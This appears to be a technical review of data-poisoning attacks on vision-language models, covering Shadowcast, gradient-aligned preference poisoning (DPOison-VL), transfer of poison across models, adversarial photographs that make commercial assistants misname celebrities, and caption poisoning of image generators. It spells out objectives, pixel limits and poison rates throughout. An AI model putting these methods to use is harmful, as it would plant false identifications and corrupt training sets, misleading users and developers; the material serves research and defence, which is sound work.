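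Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a network already trained on ImageNet. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 pictures and one poison picture. They repeated this for 1,099 test pictures, each with its own poison, and the classifier mislabelled the test picture every time. Its accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2% on average.

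The attack's perfect record is less surprising given that the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to learn, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned ones. The researchers warned that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success.

A single poison picture failed when training could change the whole network. This test used a smaller classifier and a frog picture altered to resemble an aeroplane in feature space. During training, the network's early layers changed until the frog's features were back among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed where they were. The attack exploits a flaw in the network that gives the two pictures similar features, and training on the poison picture tends to repair that flaw.

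The researchers got around this by making fifty poison pictures from different originals and overlaying a copy of the target on each at up to 30% opacity. The attack then caused the network to classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When they removed any one of these elements, the attack no longer worked reliably.

Developers usually freeze the vision encoder during instruction tuning, which prevents this kind of repair. In the two-number example, training can change the weights of the score but can't move the altered photograph from (0.9, 0.1) back to (0, 1), so the language side of the model has to learn that these features belong to Biden. Training the encoder as well might weaken Shadowcast considerably, but Xu and colleagues also froze it and did not test this.

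The attack by Shafahi and colleagues targeted one test picture, but Shadowcast has to work on any photograph of Trump, including ones the attacker has never seen. The random pairing helps because the fifty altered photographs, each aimed at a randomly chosen picture of Trump, end up scattered across the part of feature space where the encoder places him. As in the class-wide attacks on CLIP, the model can then fit the poison as well by learning a general rule as by learning fifty separate exceptions.

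### Thirty samples, then fifty

Xu and colleagues tested two label swaps. In one, the original concept was Trump and the destination concept was Biden. In the other, the original was a car's check-engine light and the destination was the low-fuel light. Confusing the two lights could do practical harm, since a driver whose engine is failing would go to a petrol station instead of a garage.

The researchers mainly attacked the version of LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. They fine-tuned it with its developers' settings, including LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For each task, they made 200 to 300 poison samples, then randomly chose between 5 and 200 of them to mix with the 3,500 clean examples.

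The model trained on each sample in this data once, in batches of 128, for a total of 28 updates. An average batch contained about two of the fifty poison samples.

The researchers then showed the model 200 new photographs of Trump and asked "Who is this person?" They counted the attack as successful if the answer mentioned Joe Biden but not Donald Trump. For the warning light, they asked what the light meant and scored the answers by a similar rule.

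With 30 poison samples, a rate of just under 0.9%, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With more than 50, or 1.4%, it succeeded over 95% of the time for Trump and over 80% for the engine light.

Xu and colleagues don't explain why the warning light was harder, but it may be because pictures of it vary more. Some show an engine symbol, some show the word "CHECK", and others probably show a whole instrument panel with the light as a small detail. For a picture with an orange "CHECK" sign, the clean model read the word and explained it. The poisoned model wrote about "the orange low fuel light", which got the colour right, and the rest of its answer sounded sensible.

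The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on VizWiz and GQA, the two general collections of picture questions.

| Poison samples | Trump to Biden: VizWiz | Trump to Biden: GQA | Engine light to fuel light: VizWiz | Engine light to fuel light: GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.28 | 59.72 | 56.28 | 59.72 |
| 10 | 56.33 | 59.55 | 56.19 | 59.65 |
| 50 | 56.24 | 59.81 | 56.25 | 59.62 |
| 100 | 56.15 | 59.49 | 56.66 | 59.63 |
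| 200 | 56.32 | 59.48 | 56.21 | 60.13 |

No score changed by more than about 0.4 points at any dose, and some went up. The clean model's scores varied by 0.15 to 0.17 points between runs, so most of these differences are probably noise. But neither collection is designed to test whether a model can recognise politicians, so the scores are a poor measure of side effects close to the attack, such as errors about other public figures.

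Xu and colleagues also ran a "persuasion attack", in which the destination concept is a claim instead of a name. In one test, a poisoned model described a hamburger and fries as healthy food. In a second persuasion test, the clean model already called video games good for physical health for about half of the pictures, so the attack had less to change.

### Other questions and another model

A user might not ask "Who is this person?" in those words, so the researchers also tried "What is the name of this person?" and a request to identify the individual in the picture, along with two new wordings of the warning light prompt. The attack still worked with all of them.

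None of these questions appeared in the fine-tuning data, which paired the altered photographs only with descriptions. If the model had only memorised captions, it should have had trouble answering new questions. It more likely learned to connect Trump's features with Biden's name, and could use that connection in any sentence that called for a name.

The attack also worked on MiniGPT-v2, another open model of the same size, when the researchers used its own encoder to make the poison. Fifty samples were enough for a success rate above 50% across the two label tasks and the two persuasion tasks. That success rate is well below the figures for LLaVA-1.5, even though training went through the data twice. But the two models had different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't show which is inherently easier to poison. The poisoned model again scored about the same as the clean model on general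 benchmarks.

### Poison made with the wrong encoder

All of these results require the attacker to have the victim's encoder. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which followed up *Poison Frogs*, calls feature collision reliable when the attacker has the victim's network. But different networks produce different features from the same picture, so an altered photograph of Biden may lie next to Trump in one model's feature space but not in another's.

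The two-number example shows how this makes the attack harder. Suppose the altered photograph lands at (0.4, 0.6) instead of (0.9, 0.1) in the victim's feature space. The clean model scores it 0.2 and already calls it Biden, so training has no error to correct and changes the weights less. Each weight change also shifts Trump's score less, because the picture's first number is smaller. To turn Trump's score positive, the attacker now needs a total correction of more than 2.5 times the picture's features, compared with 1.1 times before. More poison samples can partly offset this.

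Xu and colleagues made poison with InstructBLIP and with MiniGPT-v2, then used it to train LLaVA-1.5. The three models have different vision encoders, connectors and language-model weights. The attack was weaker overall than when the poison was made with LLaVA's own encoder, but it generally still worked, and its success on both label tasks rose with the number of poison samples. Poison made with LLaVA-1.5 also worked on MiniGPT-v2, though again less well.

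The researchers think the poison transfers for the same reason that doctored pictures often fool several vision models at once. Models that learn from similar pictures tend to share some weaknesses. In the paper's opening example, poison made with MiniGPT-v2 led LLaVA-1.5 to call Trump "the U.S. president Joe Biden" at a podium.

An attacker could probably do better by using several substitute models at once. Xu and colleagues used one at a time, but the 2019 paper describes a feature distance that covers several networks, scaled so that no single network dominates. For InstructBLIP, which randomly resizes and crops images during training, Xu and colleagues adapted the poison to both operations. In separate tests, the attack remained mostly effective under cropping and JPEG compression of the training pictures.

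### Missing comparisons and a later failure

The success rate alone doesn't prove that the altered pixels caused the error. Xu and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones, but they reported no test with unaltered versions of the same fifty Biden photographs and their captions. Fifty descriptions of "the current U.S. president Joe Biden" could make a model more likely to use that name for any man in a suit. In the two-number example, an unaltered photograph of Biden doesn't change Trump's score, but real photographs of the two men have a lot in common.

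Later evidence suggests that the altered pixels caused most of the misidentifications. Jian and Yang ran a similar comparison in preference tuning. When they used Biden photographs with random noise instead of the calculated changes, the model misnamed Trump only 2.5% of the time. This evidence is indirect because they studied a different training stage and newer models, but with a rate that low, the captions alone probably could not account for the 95%.

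All the test photographs for this task showed Trump, so the success rate also can't distinguish a model that swaps the two names from one that calls every well-known politician "Biden". The two-number example makes the second mistake, because its weights of 0.35 and 1.15 give a positive score to any picture whose two numbers are both above zero, whoever is in it. A real model has many more dimensions for telling people apart, but Xu and colleagues reported no results for other politicians. This also matters to the attacker, since users would soon notice a model that called Barack Obama and Emmanuel Macron "Joe Biden" too.

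Both label tasks also used similar concepts. The two warning lights are small dashboard symbols that look about as similar as the two politicians in suits. In each case, the features have to change fairly little, and most of the rest of the caption still fits the original concept.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares twelve attacks on vision-language models, tested Shadowcast on a harder task, substituting one concept for another from a different category. The success rate was 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. With a poison rate of about 1% and 20,000 clean examples, the attack used roughly four times as many poison samples as Xu and colleagues had needed.

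The benchmark researchers attribute the failure to the distance between the concepts, since Shadowcast was designed for swaps within a single domain. That is plausible, because a limit of 8 brightness steps may be too small to shift a picture's features from one kind of thing to another. But several other conditions had also changed. The clean data mixed captions with questions and dialogues, and the researchers trained all the weights of the language model and connector instead of using LoRA. They did not repeat the Trump–Biden task under these conditions, so their result of zero shows that Shadowcast can fail completely, but not which change caused the failure.

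The result may depend especially on the size of the clean set. A larger and more varied set than the one Xu and colleagues used would be more likely to contain correctly named photographs of Trump, which could weaken the poison.

LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 date from 2023, and later models use different encoders and training methods. Jian and Yang used Trump and Biden again with models from 2025, but they poisoned preference data. Plain feature collision worked so poorly on that data that they needed another way to choose the pixel changes.

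## The same misidentification through preference data

Preference tuning usually comes last, and poison from an earlier stage may not survive it. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, so that requests for a joker produced pictures of Donald Trump. When they then tuned the model with a clean reward signal based on human preferences, the effect gradually faded.

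An attacker can avoid this problem by poisoning the preference data itself. Jian and Yang did so in October 2026, using the Trump and Biden photographs from Shadowcast and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a more recent family of open models. When 2% of the data was poisoned, the two-billion-parameter version misidentified Trump as Joe Biden in 79.8% of new photographs. They named the attack DPOison-VL, after the training method it exploits.

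### How a model learns from pairs of answers

That method, DPO, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers had previously needed two steps to train a model on human preferences. They trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people like, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers with a high reward, without letting it drift too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the second step has a known form, which lets a developer write the reward in terms of the language model itself:

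r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + C.

π and π_ref are again the probabilities from the current model and the frozen reference copy, and C is the same for every answer to a given question. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference copy. A standard assumption about human choices is that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward). C cancels out of the difference, which leaves βm and so gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βm). Here m is how much the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one, in log-probability, since the reference copy.

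For a vision-language model, the probabilities depend on the picture as well as the question.

Training changes the model's weights in the direction

βσ(−βm) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of numbers showing how strongly each weight affects a quantity. A step makes the chosen answer likelier relative to the rejected one. The factor in front sets how much the pair counts, and it shrinks as the model learns the pair. With β at 0.1, the value Jian and Yang used, it starts at 0.05 and drops to 0.027 once m reaches 10.

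It starts at 0.05 for every pair, including those the model already gets right, because the model and its reference copy are identical at that point and m is zero. In instruction tuning, an answer to which the model already assigns a probability near 1 leaves little to correct. DPO measures progress from the reference copy, so a pair that teaches the difference between Biden and Trump starts with full weight even if the model never confuses them. An easy, correctly annotated pair can therefore have a real effect on the model.

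### A pair with nothing wrong in it

Jian and Yang set aside 277 photographs of each man to make poisoned training data. The model they planned to attack answered questions about each photograph 16 times, and they kept only the answers that named exactly one of the two men.

Each poison sample contains a photograph of Biden, the question "Who is this person?" and two answers. The chosen answer describes the photograph, and the rejected one is the model's earlier answer about a photograph of Trump. In a published example, the chosen answer names Biden and mentions his blue suit jacket and the two microphones in front of him. The rejected answer names Trump and describes a dark suit and a blue tie. Any honest annotator would choose the answer that names Biden. The attacker then alters the photograph by at most 8 brightness steps per colour value and leaves the rest of the sample unchanged.

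The attacker's data pairs pictures of Biden with "Biden" as the preferred answer and "Trump" as the rejected one. It contains no pictures of Trump, yet the trained model calls Trump "Biden".

This is possible because a preference determines which answer should become more likely for one picture, but not which weights must change to make it so. The model uses the same weights for every photograph, so an update for one picture also changes its answers about others. With an ordinary photograph of Biden, the side effect on pictures of Trump is small. The attacker looks for changes to the Biden photograph's pixels that make this effect large and shift the answers about Trump in the intended direction.

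### Choosing pixels by their side effects

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) developed this approach, called gradient alignment, for image classifiers. If nobody checked the data, an attacker would add the original picture with a false label, and training on it would push the model's weights in a certain direction. A clean-label attacker can't add that picture, but can alter correctly labelled ones until training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. In one example, altered pictures of Labradors caused a classifier to mislabel an otter.

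To adapt this to a model that writes, Jian and Yang needed a number for how strongly the model favours the right answer on pictures of Trump. They call it the preference margin:

T(θ) = average over the Trump photographs of [s(correct answer) − s(attacker's answer)].

θ stands for the model's weights, and s is the logarithm of an answer's probability divided by its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. The division comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, and stops long answers from scoring badly merely because they are long. If the correct answer averages −0.5 per token and the attacker's −0.8, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means that the model finds the "Biden" answer likelier.

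Ideally, the attacker would choose the pixels that give the lowest margin after the developer has finished training. But he would have to work back through the entire training run to see how each pixel affects the result, which takes far too much computing time and memory. Jian and Yang instead approximate the run with its first step:

T(θ₁) ≈ T(θ₀) − η⟨g_t, g_c + g_p⟩.

θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The three gradients belong to the preference margin (g_t), the loss on the clean pairs (g_c) and the loss on the poison pairs (g_p). The angle brackets mean that matching entries of two lists are multiplied and the results added up. In words, the margin falls to the extent that the training step points along the margin's own gradient. The altered pixels affect only g_p, so the attacker searches for pixels that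 make g_p point the same way as g_t.

Suppose a model had only two weights, the margin started at 0.5 and g_t was (4, 1). An unaltered pair about Biden might have the gradient (−1, 4). Its dot product with g_t is −4 + 4 = 0, so a step on this pair leaves the margin unchanged. If the attacker alters the photograph until the gradient is (3, 2), the statement about Biden is still correct, but the product is 12 + 2 = 14. With a learning rate of 0.02, each ordinary training step on the altered pair then lowers the margin by 0.28, and after two steps it is −0.06.

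The search maximises the cosine similarity between g_p and g_t, with a small penalty for large pixel changes. It starts from random noise and runs for 200 rounds. The changes are typically about 5 brightness steps. Jian and Yang used OpenAI's GPT-6-luna to check that the pictures kept their meaning, and reported no test with human viewers.

Gradient alignment and feature collision would be the same in the simple model from the Shadowcast example. That model computed a name directly from two features, so the push from a picture was a multiple of its features. In a real network, the push depends on many layers and on the words of both answers, so the two methods can produce different pixels. Geiping and colleagues found that their poison pictures did not cluster around the original picture in feature space.

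After altering the pictures, the attacker picks the best pairs. Each pair z gets a score,

ψ(z) = −λ⟨∇T, ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)⟩,

where λ is the factor βσ(−βm) from the DPO step. The score estimates how much training on that pair would lower the margin. For the Trump–Biden task, Jian and Yang had 1,195 candidate pairs and needed about 246 for a rate of 2%, so they took those with the highest scores. The same photograph could appear in several pairs with different answers.

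They also tested this estimate on a task in which the model learns to call red cars blue. After a single training step, the predicted changes in the margin closely matched the real ones, and the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. During normal training, the highest-scoring pairs kept the margin lower than randomly chosen pairs did.

### What the theorem covers

A real training run has many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Jian and Yang prove a theorem about when the margin will still turn negative, which they call preference inversion. After H steps,

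T(θ_H) ≤ T(θ₀) − Hη(A₀ − ε), with ε = (η/2)[L_A G(H − 1) + L_T G²].

A₀ measures how well the gradient of the whole training set, clean and poisoned, aligns with the margin's gradient at the start. ε allows for drift, because this initial measurement becomes less reliable as the weights change. The margin must end up negative if A₀ is greater than T(θ₀)/(Hη) + ε. This condition requires the alignment to be strong enough to overcome the model's initial preference for the right answer within H steps, even after allowing for drift. More steps give the poison more time but also increase the drift, so the condition is easiest to meet at some intermediate number of steps.

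The theorem also relates the quality of the poison to the amount. If κ is the threshold that A₀ must exceed, and the clean and poison pairs have average scores of ψ_c and ψ_p, the poison rate has to be above

(κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ).

This applies when the clean data alone falls short of the threshold. For example, with κ at 2, ψ_c at 0 and ψ_p at 102, the attacker needs a poisoning rate above 2%. If the poison pairs score below κ on average, no number of them will satisfy the condition.

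The proof assumes that the margin's gradient and the alignment change no faster than the limits L_T and L_A as the weights move, and that the training gradient never exceeds a size G. It also assumes plain gradient descent over the full dataset at every step, whereas the experiments used batches of 64 and AdamW, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Jian and Yang acknowledge that their theory does not extend to AdamW. They also give no values for L_T, L_A or G, so it isn't clear whether any of their experiments met the condition, though an attack can succeed without meeting it.

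The guarantee also covers only the average margin on the attacker's own Trump photographs, not new photographs or what the model will write about any photograph. DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference copy, without making the chosen answer the more likely one. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen answer was more likely per token than the rejected one in only about half of their training examples.

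*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that text models can prefer an attacker's answer far more often than they give it. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. But on new prompts, one gave such an answer only 30% of the time and the other 7%.

The red-car task showed the opposite pattern. After two rounds of training, the average margin had only come close to zero, yet the model called about two-thirds of the red cars blue. This may be because the margin compares full descriptions. The attacker's answer describes a different car in a different street, so most of its words fit the picture badly even if the model has become more likely to say "blue".

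### A politician, a car and a traffic light

Jian and Yang tested three swaps: Trump to Biden, a red car to a blue car, and a red traffic light to a green one. The traffic light swap would be the most dangerous in a system that helps people cross the road.

The clean training set had 12,283 preference pairs and 5,392 different images. In 5,172 of the pairs, the answers were general descriptions, and the other 7,111 were yes-or-no questions about objects. The researchers trained each model on the combined data twice, using LoRA. They tested it on 200 new photographs of the original concept and 200 of the destination concept, and averaged the results over three runs. A language model judged the answers, and its scores were close to those from a human check.

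The table gives the attack success rate for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smaller Qwen model, under different kinds of training data.

| Added to the clean pairs | Trump called Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5% poison) | Red light called green (2% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Correct pairs, random noise in the pictures | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct pairs, feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
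| Correct pairs, gradient alignment, chosen at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Correct pairs, gradient alignment, highest scores | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Swapped preferences, unaltered pictures | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Correct pairs with random noise had almost no effect on any of the tasks, so the calculated pixel changes must have caused the errors. Choosing the pairs by score added another 6 or 7 percentage points on each task, a modest gain compared with the effect of the pixel changes.

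For the last row, Jian and Yang took unaltered photographs of Trump and marked "Biden" as the better answer. This open swap worked slightly better than the hidden attack for Trump and slightly worse for cars. The 4-point difference for Trump is 8 photographs out of 200, too few to show that swapping is the stronger method.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies swapped preferences in text models. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who can mark the wrong answer as better but can't change the question or the answers. The paper shows how to replace a set of swaps with a smaller one that has the same effect on the reward model. The reduction is largest when comparisons far outnumber the reward model's features, because many different sets of swaps then have the same combined effect. An annotator can use this method without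 altering any pictures. The attack by Jian and Yang suits someone who can contribute examples but expects an honest person to check the preferences.

The poisoned model still named Biden correctly in 86.0% of his photographs, compared with 88.5% after clean training. Accuracy on blue cars and green lights rose from about 90% to 97% or more, probably because the poison pairs also taught the model to name those colours correctly. For the traffic-light task, scores on VizWiz and GQA stayed within a point of the clean model's at every poison rate from 2% to 5%.

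As with Shadowcast, there were no tests on other politicians. In one published answer, the model wrote of a Trump photograph, "This is Joe Biden, the 46th President of the United States", and added another detail from Biden's biography, that he was a former vice president.

The larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was no safer on the car task, calling red cars blue 86.0% of the time at the same 5% poison rate. In a separate test of the Trump–Biden attack with 5% poison, the success rate varied by at most 8.5 points across three wordings of the question. Further training didn't remove the error. With 8% poison, the attack on Qwen3-VL-2B still worked after five rounds, although its success with cars declined somewhat after the second.

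### Why feature collision did so badly

Feature collision made LLaVA-1.5 misname Trump more than 95% of the time in Shadowcast, but only 12.5% of the time with preference data. Jian and Yang suggest the rate was lower because the answers in preference data are more nuanced than a classifier's labels. That can't be the full explanation, because Shadowcast also used descriptions in ordinary sentences.

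If the collision were perfect, a correct pair about Biden would work like a swapped preference on a picture of Trump, and swapped preferences succeeded 83.8% of the time. Feature collision's much lower success rate suggests that the altered photographs never came close enough to Trump's in the features that mattered for training. This is an inference, since Jian and Yang did not report how close the features came.

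One possible reason is that Qwen3-VL has a newer encoder, which may be more resistant to changes of 8 brightness steps. Another is that feature collision penalizes every difference between two sets of features, including differences in background and clothing that have little to do with the name, while gradient alignment can concentrate the same small pixel changes on whatever affects the answer.

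Changes to the encoder during training could also undo a collision. When Geiping and colleagues trained an 18-layer classifier from scratch, feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of cases and gradient alignment in 90%. With a 6-layer network, feature collision succeeded in 52.5% and gradient alignment in 86.25%. But training from scratch changes a network far more than LoRA does, and Jian and Yang do not state whether they applied LoRA to the vision encoder. This explanation is therefore less convincing for Qwen3-VL.

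Preference data itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Duan and colleagues got feature collision to work on preference data for image generators, with the same limit of 8 brightness steps and a poison rate of 2%. Each of their samples had a prompt and two images, and the preferred image secretly had the features of something the attacker wanted. One attack made the model produce strawberries when a prompt contained "fruit". With DPO, it succeeded 96.88% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose image encoder stayed frozen.

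That attack differs from a misidentification in several ways, one of which is that it relies on a trigger phrase in the request. A more direct test would use feature collision in the instruction tuning of Qwen3-VL, with the same photographs of Trump and Biden. If it failed there too, the failures would more likely be due to the newer model than to the preference data.

### Poison made with another model

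The attacker in these experiments has a complete copy of the model from before preference tuning. Shadowcast's attacker needed only the vision encoder, but gradient alignment also requires gradients from the language model. This "white-box" assumption is realistic if a developer downloads a public model and applies preference tuning directly. It is less realistic if the developer first does private instruction tuning, because the attacker's copy would then be out of date. Jian and Yang did not test that case.

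They tested poisoned data made with Qwen3-VL-2B on three other models, two of them from another open family, InternVL3.5. As a control, they trained each model on the same pairs with unaltered pictures.

| Model trained on the poison | Trump called Biden, unaltered pictures | Trump called Biden, altered pictures | Biden named correctly, altered pictures | Red light called green, altered pictures |
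|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 16.0% | 84.5% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.5% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% |

The attack transferred to every model, but far less effectively. A model that misnames Trump in one photograph out of six is still faulty, though a user who tried a second picture would probably get the right answer. The attack transferred best for traffic lights. For cars, it was about as ineffective as for Trump, with success rates of 15.0% to 18.5%.

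The attack's low success rate for Trump on the InternVL models may be due more to their frequent refusals to identify people than to any resistance to the poisoned data. Before any preference tuning, the larger model did not identify Biden in any of his photographs. After poisoning, it said "Biden" for 12.0% of the Biden photographs and 12.5% of the Trump photographs. If it refused about equally often for both men, it must have called Trump "Biden" nearly every time it gave him a name.

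The refusals don't explain the result for Qwen3-VL-8B, which named Biden readily. The pixel changes may have transferred poorly to that model. The answers in the pairs may also have mattered, since they apparently came from the smaller model and the larger one might have phrased them differently. Jian and Yang did not separate these two effects.

### Other ways to train on preferences

Jian and Yang used standard DPO in all their experiments. They expect gradient alignment to work with related methods, but have not tried it. Duan and colleagues attacked a second type of training, in which a reward model learns from the preferences and then scores new pictures as the main model produces them. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs for the same request. If the reward model has learned to give strawberries higher scores, it rewards them again in every round.

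Under GRPO, the strawberry attack succeeded 89.84% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5. An attempt to turn cats into anime drawings succeeded only 1.95% of the time. The clean model had produced no such drawings in 256 attempts, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces at least occasionally. The same limit could protect a vision-language model that never calls Trump "Biden" before the attack, though nobody in these studies tested that.

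Duan and colleagues also tested whether people would label the poisoned pairs as the attack requires. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs, and the majority preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of them. In a separate check for anything suspicious, they flagged 0.83% of the altered pictures. Jian and Yang's pairs should be even easier to annotate as intended, because one of the two answers names the wrong man.

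*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO can score answers with a fixed rule, such as whether a calculation is correct, which leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. However, a rule for naming people in photographs would still need a list of correct names, and an attacker who could edit that list could flip the labels directly.

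## Altered photographs that fool deployed models, corrupt captions or protect privacy

Small pixel changes can give one picture nearly the same features as another, and they have uses besides planting a wrong name. An attacker can use the altered picture to fool a deployed model, or post it where a developer's captioning software will misdescribe it and spoil a training set. People can also alter photographs of themselves so that a model trained on the photographs doesn't learn who they are. Researchers tried all three uses in 2025 and 2026, and their results give some idea of how poison like Shadowcast's might work on models the attacker can't inspect.

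### Ten celebrities and four commercial models

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered photographs of ten celebrities so that models already in public use mistook them for one another. This is a test-time attack, so the models misread only the altered pictures. "Laundering" refers to the way an attacker's false claim gains the authority of a well-known assistant, because users assume that its answer concerns the picture they see on the screen. In another test, ChatGPT said a photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing was fake.

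The researchers had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models, so they made the pictures with several public CLIP encoders at once. They looked for the altered picture x that solves

maximise Σ cos(f(x), f(t)) over x, subject to ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Here s is the photograph to be altered, t is a photograph of the person whose name the attacker wants the model to give, f stands for each encoder in turn, and cos is cosine similarity. This is feature collision again, with the same limit of 8 brightness steps as Shadowcast. Unlike in Shadowcast, the altered picture shows the person to be misnamed.

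The ten celebrities included Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift, Jackie Chan and Shah Rukh Khan. Zhang and colleagues altered each person's photograph nine times, once towards each of the others, and asked four models who was in each one of the 90 resulting pictures. The targeted success rate is the share of pictures for which the model gave the name the attacker had chosen. The untargeted rate is the share for which it failed to give the right name.

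| Model | Chosen wrong name (targeted) | Right name missing (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

Stopping a model from naming a person correctly was much easier than making it give a particular wrong name. Gemini missed the right name for 76 of the 90 pictures but gave the chosen wrong name for only 20. The untargeted figures are less certain, because they include any face a model could not have named even without the alteration, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models named the unaltered photographs correctly. The targeted figures hardly have this problem, since a model is unlikely to call Jackie Chan "Shakira" by accident.

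The targeted rate matters more to a poisoner, who needs the altered photographs of Biden to land near Trump in feature space. If they move away from Biden's features in no particular direction, training will attach Biden's name to an arbitrary spot, and the model will still name Trump correctly. Judging by the table, a picture made with public encoders gets close enough to the target to change a commercial model's answer roughly a fifth to a half of the time. A poisoner could succeed with a weaker effect from each picture, because dozens of them work together. But Zhang and colleagues did not train any models, so this is an argument from analogy.

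The targeted rate depended heavily on the size of the pixel changes. It was close to zero on all four models with a limit of 4 brightness steps, and well above the figures in the table with a limit of 16. Even at 8 steps, the changes are sometimes visible in a high-resolution picture. Attackers who don't know the victim's encoder will therefore find their changes harder to hide than *Poison Frogs* suggested, where 2 steps were enough against a network the attacker had full access to.

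The attack worked better between similar people. It succeeded more often between two men or two women than across the sexes, and least often, at 23%, when it altered a man's picture towards a woman. The success rate was 62% both among the white celebrities and between the two South Asian ones, though the second figure comes from only two altered pictures. Pose and camera angle may explain part of this pattern, but it is still consistent with the suspicion that results for Trump and Biden overstate how well the method works.

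A model may not be able to catch such an error by checking its answer online. Google's reverse image search returned pages about Musk for a photograph of Trump altered in this way. Even a screenshot of an altered picture misled reverse image search, so the changes can survive some of the quality loss that pictures undergo on the web.

### What assistants' makers allow

Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the comparison because both refused to identify people. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, current in November 2026, Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* applies an equivalent rule to the company's Nova models and extends it to documents and videos.

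OpenAI's position is harder to establish from its help pages. Its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including rotated text and medical scans, and none concerns naming people. This omission doesn't amount to permission, and GPT 5.4 did refuse in the tests. Google permits naming in at least one setting, which raises fewer worries about strangers. Its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* explains that the assistant in its photo app can use the names users have given to groups of faces in their own library.

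Refusing to name people protects a model against the Trump–Biden attack, but not against attacks involving warning lights or cars. Models also refuse inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article about a man arrested for drug dealing, moving its features towards those of a photograph of Musk, and asked who the article was about. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered "Musk" five times out of five, while GPT 5.4 and Claude declined. When the researchers did the same with a report of the death of Ahn Sung-ki, a South Korean actor, GPT 5.4 and Claude both named Musk on every attempt, although the article gave Ahn's name in plain text. Of the six models tested, only Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly.

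The researchers suspect that the two models had refused earlier because the first article concerned a crime. A question about a news article may also look like a request to read a name from the page, which the rules would presumably allow. Either way, the published rule did not stop a false identification.

However, text in the picture usually hinders the attack. When the researchers altered only the photograph inside the screenshot and not the text, the attack failed on every model. The model also gave the right name when a question directed it to the text.

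### False captions from the developer's own software

An attacker can also aim the altered picture at a model that writes training data for other models. In 2025, researchers described one such attack, called Adversarial Mislabeling Poison, or AMP. It ultimately targets image generators, which learn from millions of captioned images. Captions from the web are often poor, so since OpenAI's DALL-E 3, developers have commonly used a vision-language model to write better ones.

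The attacker alters a photograph of, say, a statue until its features nearly match those of a photograph of a cat, then posts it online. Visitors to the page still see a statue, but the developer's captioning model describes a cat. The developer stores the picture with that description, discarding any truthful caption it had on the web. The result is the same kind of dirty-label poison that Carlini and Terzis had to plant by hand, even though the attacker wrote no false text.

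Feature collision again produced the pixel changes, with a looser limit of 16 brightness steps. The researchers tested three open captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, on two collections of photographs. An attack counted as a success if the caption mentioned the cat, left out the statue, and matched the cat photograph better than the statue photograph, as measured by CLIP. Attacks succeeded 89% to 93% of the time on one collection and 71% to 73% on the other. The first collection's photographs were more detailed, which probably left more room to hide the changes. The wording of the caption request made little difference.

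To test the false captions, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on 12,500 captioned pictures. They attacked 25 concepts at once, with 125 poison samples for each. The model failed to show the requested concept in 95% of pictures, compared with 9% for a clean model. The same poison also worked on two larger generators, with failure rates of 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX.

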